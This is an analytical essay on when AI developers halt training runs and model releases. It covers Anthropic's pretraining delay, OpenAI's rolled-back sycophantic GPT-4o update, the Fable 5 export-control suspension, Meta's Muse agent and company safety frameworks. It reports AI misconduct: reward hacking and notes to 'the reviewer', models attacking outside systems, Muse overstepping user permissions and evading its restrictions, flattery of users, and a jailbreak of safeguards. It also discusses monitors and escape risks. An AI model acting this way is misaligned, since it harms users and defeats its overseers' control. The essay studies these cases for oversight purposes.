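On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic now required better alignment and security than it had. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the decision was at least five weeks old.

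A change from November to January could mean about five to thirteen weeks, depending on the exact dates. Amodei gave the length as "at least six weeks", with a possible extension.

Holding the run before it starts makes most sense for security, because there are no new weights to guard yet and engineers can more easily prepare a secure cluster before a huge run occupies it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious, but finding so many in the same year as the spring effort shows that the effort had left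 much undone.

Some of the alignment work also has to come before pretraining. Anthropic was improving its pretraining data, which cannot help a model already trained on the old data. It was assessing whether significant new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor while the model's design was still easy to change. It was also improving its RL environments, but these are a weaker reason to wait because the model will not use them until after pretraining.

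In April Anthropic drew 150 engineers from product teams and set conditions for their return. In the autumn it moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment and security work. It then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Rojas reported that the dozens who moved first in the autumn would stay in their new work indefinitely.

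The hold makes this reassignment easier, because people who would have been running the new model's pretraining have less to do until January. The restart is harder to staff, because if they all return then, the safety projects lose them just as the new model starts to need protection, and if they stay, the run begins with fewer experienced people.

Anthropic has continued its smaller research. Rojas noted that Amodei expects this work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Small experiments let researchers compare designs before they commit a large cluster, so an extra six weeks of them could make the January run more efficient, although they cannot replace it.

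METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The faster pace also strengthens the case for waiting, since security staff have about half as long to prepare for each advance.

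### Releases, internal use and the 14-day wait

Amodei also disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for prohibited purposes, were not good enough for more capable models. It separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

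Johnson presented the six weeks as the length of the release hold, but in the passage he quoted, the end of that hold depends on better classifiers and has no set date. The release and pretraining holds could end months apart. The models waiting for release already exist, while the model waiting for pretraining may not reach customers for a long time.

Anthropic kept selling and updating its products. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentioned such updates alongside the hold. Amodei described the hold only as recent, so it may have begun after 9 November, or it may cover models more capable than these two.

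The essay's most experimental measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build its successors. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

During the wait, staff can still use the new model for alignment, security and safety work, according to Tech Trenches. This exemption is sensible because those teams need to study the model before others rely on it, but it will be hard to apply. For example, better RL environments make a model both more capable and less likely to cheat, so a team building them could reasonably describe its work as either capabilities or safety.

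How much the wait disrupts Anthropic's work depends on how often it trains such models. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a frontier model that often, the rule would apply about 29% of the time. Capabilities researchers would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the advantage of the new one. Much of the wait would also overlap with testing that the company does anyway.

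Johnson reported that Anthropic has also brought in outside evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". These evaluators may notice reasons to interrupt work, though their presence does not itself interrupt any.

### Acting before an incident and after one

| When | What Anthropic interrupted | What prompted it | What let work resume |
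|---|---|---|---|
| February | Three days of RL on Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking | An earlier checkpoint and changed environments |
| April, for about a month | Changes to production RL environments | Overloaded review and faulty software | Repair and re-certification |
| Early April to early summer | Most new product features and some research | Exposure growing faster than defences | Exit criteria for each team |
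| After the July disclosures | Cybersecurity evaluations | Claude's attacks on real systems | Stronger isolation, new rules for testers and live monitoring |
| After the July disclosures, for several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments | The same attacks | A new classifier, or manual review |
| Autumn | General release of some new models | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Better classifiers |
| November to January or later | Pretraining of the next model | A higher standard for alignment and security | Progress that satisfies Anthropic |

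Anthropic had more choice over what to stop in the early interventions. In February, engineers could save most of the run, and in April the company could ask environment owners to make repairs while others rebuilt the software. After July, it had to stop outside partners' work as well as its own, then write rules for partners whose systems it did not control.

When Anthropic planned the spring security effort, it had to guess where trouble would come from. It concentrated on theft, access and its own infrastructure, but the failure came from a partner's test environment. An incident settles much of that uncertainty. In the threshold for halting, p (the chance that the concern is real) rises close to 1, and d (the chance that a halt leads to a repair) also rises because investigators know where to look. By then, part of the harm has already happened. Mythos 5's package had reached 15 systems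 before Anthropic knew about it.

A precaution is also harder to evaluate afterwards. Anthropic cannot observe how Mythos Preview would have behaved without the rollback, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as its experiment with the 80 flawed environments. The later investigation did not find a clear link between flawed environments and the July incidents. It found biased reasoning in some training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

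Every 2026 intervention in the table, including the February rollback, came after an incident, because the early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic did not discover that attack until August, and it began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. If Anthropic had searched its evaluation transcripts for unexpected internet access in February, it might have fixed the open connection months earlier without stopping any training.

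## Which other AI launches were delayed, withdrawn or kept to date?

In May 2024 OpenAI released a new ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, on the date its leaders had set, after staff had squeezed the safety tests into a single week. Almost a year later, the company withdrew an update to the model within days because it made ChatGPT flatter users. Accounts from inside the company include the arguments for and against going ahead in both cases. OpenAI mostly left such arguments out when it announced its 2026 halts.

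### Testing GPT-4o to a fixed date

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though a spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to work. The team had rehearsed for a few weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time.

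In April the team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this makes a warning much easier to act on, because the company no longer has to miss the launch date. In the threshold for halting, C becomes the difference in value between the two versions. But a fallback is useful only if the testers find the problem in time, and a single week leaves little time to follow up an odd result.

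Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the result is weak evidence about the process. A model that was likely to be safe would probably have passed a longer test too.

Outside testing continued after the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, more than 100 outside testers worked with versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of the later testing may have covered multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. OpenAI published the report on 8 August, about three months after the launch.

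In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it added monitoring and restricted the most advanced functions as a precaution (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by leaving out safeguards that its own framework requires at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

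OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the safety report released with the model, which explained when the extra safeguards apply. The group complained after the launch, so OpenAI was not ignoring an earlier warning. But the dispute does show a weakness in rules written in advance. If the wording is ambiguous, the company may end up interpreting it when a launch is already planned and one reading would delay it.

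### The update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The resulting model showed what is usually called sycophancy, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

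OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who still had the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no launch test for it.

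OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

A favourable result is evidence against a problem only if the problem would have made that result less likely. People tend to like flattery, so an A/B test based on what users like may score a sycophantic model higher than a sound one. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that the A/B test looks good for 90% of those updates and 80% of sound ones. A good result then raises the probability of a problem slightly, from 10% to about 11%. If expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, their unease raises it from 11% to about 38%. In this example the testers' vague unease is much stronger evidence than the A/B result, because they were reacting to the sycophancy and the A/B test was not measuring it.

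That does not make hunches generally better than measurements. If the testers had also felt uneasy about half of the updates that turned out fine, the company would have learned nothing from their comments. A company can check whether its testers' doubts predict problems by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

A week's delay would also have done little harm, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it, so few people would have noticed. A problem with the update could have affected many more people, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a small probability of a problem would therefore have justified holding the update for a closer look.

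OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable, so some people had used the update for up to five days.

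OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used results on problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Like NASA before Challenger, it had been better prepared to stop for familiar dangers. OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. Under the new criteria, a tester's doubt can stop a launch, though someone still has to decide how strong the doubt must be.

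### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected security partners. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found prompts that bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

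After learning of the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

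The government therefore decided to restrict access, and Anthropic chose how to comply. An accurate nationality check would have kept Fable 5 available to American customers but not to others.

TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports Anthropic's objection that it had seen no evidence of a broad jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost very little capability when Fable 5 was taken offline.

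Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, though it reported that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the first day, officials could reasonably have worried that one successful bypass meant there were others, regardless of what this one had produced. But running the same requests through older models is quick and would have been worth doing before so many customers lost access.

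Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which continued to inconvenience some customers after the suspension ended. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

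Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale could prevent some unnecessary withdrawals, but developers who help to write it have a reason to set a high threshold for withdrawal.

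### The release OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI planned a June 2025 release for its first open-weight model since GPT-2 but delayed it for reasons unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Sam Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing".

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model a second time for safety reasons. A few days before the new release date in mid-July, Altman announced that the team needed more time for safety tests and to review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explaining the high standard: "This one can't be deprecated". He meant that the company could not retire the model once people had copies of the weights.

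OpenAI accepted this delay despite competitive pressure from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which were leading in open models (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). It released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The "indefinite" delay lasted about three weeks.

OpenAI's delay is one of the easier decisions to defend, because the release would be irreversible and the company planned to use the time for tests. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what result would have extended the delay. By contrast, Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest model, that spring because engineers were struggling to improve its capabilities, according to Fortune (2025).

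### Meta holds Muse, then lets it go

Muse is an AI agent from Meta that can send emails, make purchases and book travel for its user. It needs access to the user's accounts and often to their phone or computer. Meta had a releasable version by April 2026 but held it back to improve its security. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Among other protections, the finished product has a second agent that checks Muse's planned actions and can make it ask for permission first.

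In August a rival agent from Instinct, a company with 14 employees, was spreading quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, who ran Meta's AI work, to discuss the threat. He told them that Meta's agent, Muse, was ready to release despite the risks, according to three people cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Wang and Friedman knew that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a recent test. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September.

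Meta denies that Instinct influenced the launch date and points out that it had delayed Muse for months to get it right. Vishal Shah, its vice-president for AI products, told Reuters that the extra work had let Muse "hit the minimum bar we needed". But during launch week, an employee reported that the agent had got around its restrictions and exposed private photos.

Both accounts could be partly true. Months of work probably made Muse safer, but the rival may still have determined when that work stopped. Outsiders cannot tell without published exit criteria.

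The Indian Express judged in October that the decision had worked out so far. About 1.8 million people were using Muse every day, and it had caused only a few safety problems. A later Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, is less favourable. It drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. The agent had read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, without the user knowingly allowing it, and had booked a non-refundable holiday rental without permission. It had also sent people bank balances that were not theirs, though Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and attributed many of them to the model generating false information.

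Meta gained an early lead over its competitors, while users bore most of the privacy risk and were responsible under the company's terms for what the agent did. Meta therefore had less reason to wait than its users did. Zuckerberg has argued that liability, and users' refusal to trust badly behaved agents, give every developer a strong reason to be careful. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he described the Muse delay as part of Meta's "day-to-day work". Concerns about liability and trust may well have helped to delay Muse for about five months, but according to the three insiders, they were too weak to prevent the launch once a rival was gaining users.

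Meta held back a product but did not stop its research. Six days before the launch, Wang said the company had "not yet had to pause" work over safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Zuckerberg has called it "quite dangerous" for developers to train more advanced models and not release them, as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He argued that if one AI system can break into computers, everyone should have one to defend their own.

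### Changing course before and after release

| Launch | Planned or actual date | Concern, and who raised it | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Rushed tests; some safety staff | Keep the date, with an earlier version as a fallback | Released in May, with the safety report in August |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | The model felt "slightly off"; some expert testers | Launch because users liked it | Rollback after four days |
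| OpenAI's open-weight model | June, then mid-July 2025 | High-risk areas needed more review; OpenAI | Delay with no new date | Released on 5 August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Missing safeguards; the Midas Project, after launch | Release with precautions against cyber misuse | Dispute over what the framework requires |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | A way around its safeguards; Amazon researchers, then the US government | Suspend it for everyone to comply with the order | Back on 1 July with a stricter classifier |
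| Muse | Version ready by April 2026; no public date | Unauthorised actions; employees testing it | Hold it, then release it despite known risks | Released on 8 September, with further unauthorised actions |

A developer learns about a model's problems faster after release. OpenAI needed only a weekend of ordinary use to see what its tests had missed. But by then people have already been exposed to the problem, and a rollback cannot undo a decision someone made on a flattering chatbot's advice. The developer also has less time to find a narrow fix, which is partly why all of Fable 5's users lost access.

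A company can withdraw a model much more easily when customers have an earlier one to go back to. ChatGPT's users returned to the previous GPT-4o, and Fable 5's customers could use older Claude models. Muse was a new product, so withdrawing it would have left its users without an agent or sent them to a competitor. Holding back a new product before launch is relatively easy because nobody depends on it yet.

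OpenAI's holds on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's hold on Mythos, also came before general release. In those cases, tests had produced fairly definite evidence, such as attacks on hardened software. The decision on the sycophantic update was harder because the tests and the testers disagreed, and OpenAI had no rule for settling this.

### Overruled warnings rarely become public

Companies have more reason to announce a safety delay than to reveal that they overruled a warning. The public learned about the rushed tests of GPT-4o from people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and the account of Zuckerberg's August meeting also depends on unnamed sources. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning the public about risks.

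This can badly distort a comparison of known cases. Suppose staff raise doubts before 100 launches. Companies delay 20 of them and announce 15 of the delays. The other 80 go ahead, and eight go badly wrong. Six of the warnings about those eight later become public, along with two of the warnings about the 72 launches that go well. An outsider who knows only of the 15 delays and eight overruled warnings would think that companies heed about 65% of warnings, when they heed 20%. Overruled warnings would also seem to be right six times out of eight, when the true rate is one in ten.

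The known cases are useful for studying how these decisions happen, but they are weak evidence of how often companies ignore their own staff. OpenAI described its expert testers' unease only after it had rolled the update back. If the update had caused no trouble, the company would have had little reason to mention their unease.

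## Who can order a halt, and what ends it?

When OpenAI's tests and its expert testers disagreed about the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the company had no rule for deciding between them, and it released the update. A complete halt rule has five parts: a trigger, someone with the authority to act on it, a default for when the facts are unclear, a condition for restarting, and a record of the decision and its reasons. NASA's wind limit for shuttle launches had a clear trigger and restart condition, so nobody had to argue for stopping the way engineers worried about cold O-rings did in 1986.

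### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

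At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI set stricter security rules for Astra and let work that met them continue. This arguably complied with the framework, since the company had by then specified some controls. But OpenAI was writing the condition for restarting while its own research was held up, which gave it a reason to choose an easy one.

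The trigger depends on judgement as well as test scores. Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a capability level, and OpenAI can follow these tests with slower studies by experts. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools or prompts may bring out more later. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If OpenAI waited for this sign before halting, it would halt months late, so the framework also counts an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist as a sign of the Critical level.

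At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and ask for reports. The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, which is the arrangement's weak point. An adviser who keeps recommending expensive halts depends for reappointment on the person who has to pay for them, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

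OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it promises to publish the reasons for going ahead, but it makes no similar promise about decisions to halt or continue training.

The 2025 version of the framework also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming tests whether the defences work, but a drill would also test whether staff know who can stop a run outside working hours. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

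### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. The officer signs off on a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker, a news and commentary site. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on releasing a model, and told the board and the company's trust before going ahead.

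A required signature is stronger than advice, because the run cannot properly start without it. But Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, so its policy commits the company to stopping only if it has a significant lead over its rivals. The officer could still refuse to sign, but the public policy gives outsiders little basis for predicting when.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model approaches one. Before the external launch of a model that has reached such a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and an internal governance body reviews it. The same requirement applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The February 2025 version allowed but did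 not require a hold on further development if available safeguards were not good enough.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A High or Critical capability | A risk assessment before a more powerful run | Early-warning tests near a critical level |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Responsible Scaling Officer signs, with the chief executive deciding jointly on releases in the 2025 text | Internal governance bodies |
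| Default while facts are unclear | Start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to reach a level | No general commitment to pause | No external launch of a model at a critical level before review |
| Restart or release condition | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Risks that Anthropic judges acceptable | An approved safety case |
| Record | Internal reports, with summaries for major releases | Published risk reports | Internal safety cases |
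| Covers training? | Yes, at the Critical level | Yes, through the risk assessment | Mainly launches and some internal use |

At all three companies, the people who can order a halt work for the developer and answer to executives who also want the model. OpenAI's board is the clearest check on this, but it can reverse a decision only if it hears about it in time.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

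These procedures involve reports and meetings, so they are too slow for a model that is breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI described a faster rule in August 2026. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

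OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the alert and the teams' review each take the full 30 minutes, the activity could continue for an hour after detection.

OpenAI's rule requires the people who want a run to continue to show that the alert is false, and the run stops if nobody can determine in time whether it is. NASA did the reverse with Columbia, putting the burden of proof on the engineers who asked for pictures of the shuttle.

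This demanding standard is reasonable because a short halt is cheap. Pausing a run on 10,000 GPUs for three hours costs about $84,000 at the average H100 price of $2.80 an hour. Suppose a real breach would do $100 million of harm and a halt has a 90% chance of preventing it. A halt is then worth its cost if the chance of a real breach is above $84,000 ÷ $90 million, or about 0.1%. The teams should therefore let the run continue only if they are at least 99.9% sure that the alert is false, which is fairly described as "conclusively".

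Some evidence suggests that the alerts come early enough to be useful. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack, its new system raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into the company. A replay only shows that the system can catch an attack OpenAI already knew about. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged the model's internet access within minutes, and a person was soon reviewing the alert while the run was still going.

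*Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI has since built for stopping research jobs. The system can cut off a model's output in under a minute once someone decides to intervene. Making that decision is now probably the longest part of the delay.

OpenAI has not said whether a senior manager can overrule the three teams, or what the teams must establish before the activity resumes. The rule also covers only security boundaries, so the notes to "the reviewer" that Mythos Preview wrote in February would not have set off an alert, although they were a good reason for Anthropic to roll back the run. If most alerts turn out to be false, tired staff may start to treat a familiar pattern as conclusive proof that nothing is wrong, as NASA did with foam strikes.

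### A safety case before the run continues

The 30-minute rule applies only after something has gone wrong. On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a rule for every frontier RL run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any such run.

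*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company while it is training. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the model cannot leave its isolated environment, that monitors will detect it if it does, and that staff can stop it in time. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as red-teaming results.

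Setting out the argument this way makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose a model's attempts to escape succeed 1% of the time, and monitors miss 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 leads to an unnoticed escape. But if half of the flaws that let a model out also disable the monitoring, about one in 200 does. A reviewer who saw only the two test results could easily miss this, but anyone writing a safety case has to state and defend the assumption of independence.

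*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Such an argument is harder to make for a training run than for an aircraft, whose design does not change in flight. Reinforcement learning changes the model throughout the run, so evidence about its behaviour in the first week may not hold in the fifth. The developer would have to rely more on evidence about isolation and monitoring, and test the model again at later checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve.

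*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for each research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring.

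Of these rules, this one has the strongest default, because a job does not run without approval. Its protection depends on who gives that approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review these decisions, so a routine approval could come from people much closer to the project. Error budgets avoid this problem by using a number that both sides agreed on beforehand, but nobody has a comparable number for the risk of a training run.

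### What governments can stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power over releases. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that do not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

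The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not readily use it to stop a training run in California. The Commission does learn about some runs early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set amount of training compute.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and give it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law gives no official the power to stop a run or a release. But a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a halt clause in the framework becomes legally enforceable. The fine is small compared with a halt that costs $100 million, but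 a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with such laws, covers released models but covers internally used ones only in some cases. Zvi points out that Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework for California separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The legally binding promises may therefore be narrower than the voluntary ones.

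New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that no US public authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI before it becomes too dangerous. If so, Illinois cannot stop a training run or a release either. The article dismisses the agreement that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September as voluntary and nonbinding, so the agreement cannot force a company to stop. The claim about US authorities is slightly overstated, though, because the June export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

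| Authority | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? | Can it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Generally no, before a model is on the market | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| California | No | No | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No, it is voluntary |
| US export controls | No one has used them for this | In effect, as with Fable 5 | Not their purpose |

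The article argues that stronger powers are needed because insurance, compensation funds and similar tools work only if a company can pay for harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a large enough catastrophe, so an authority has to be able to act beforehand. Arrow and Fisher made this point about irreversible decisions, and it applies most strongly to the worst risks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

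In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. This resembles bank supervision, in which examiners work at a large bank and routinely see its records. Evaluators who see daily work can notice problems that managers would leave out of a report, which gives the public a better chance of learning about warnings that the company overruled.

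Zvi credits both companies with giving evaluators some access, but thinks they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised. He thinks the main obstacle is protecting intellectual property, since even a company with no misconduct to hide has research secrets, and arranging access around them is expensive and annoying.

In November METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, Freedom Bunker reported. METR saw the evidence and so could reach a judgement, which readers have to take largely on trust.

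The commitments give evaluators access but no power to order a halt. An evaluator who thinks a run is dangerous can tell management and perhaps the public. Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises voluntarily, so they could withdraw the access if it became inconvenient.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants the law to require some of these checks. In June 2026 he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay arguing that AI is advancing far faster than legislation. He called for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Qualified third parties would do the testing, and a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service, as The Decoder reported.

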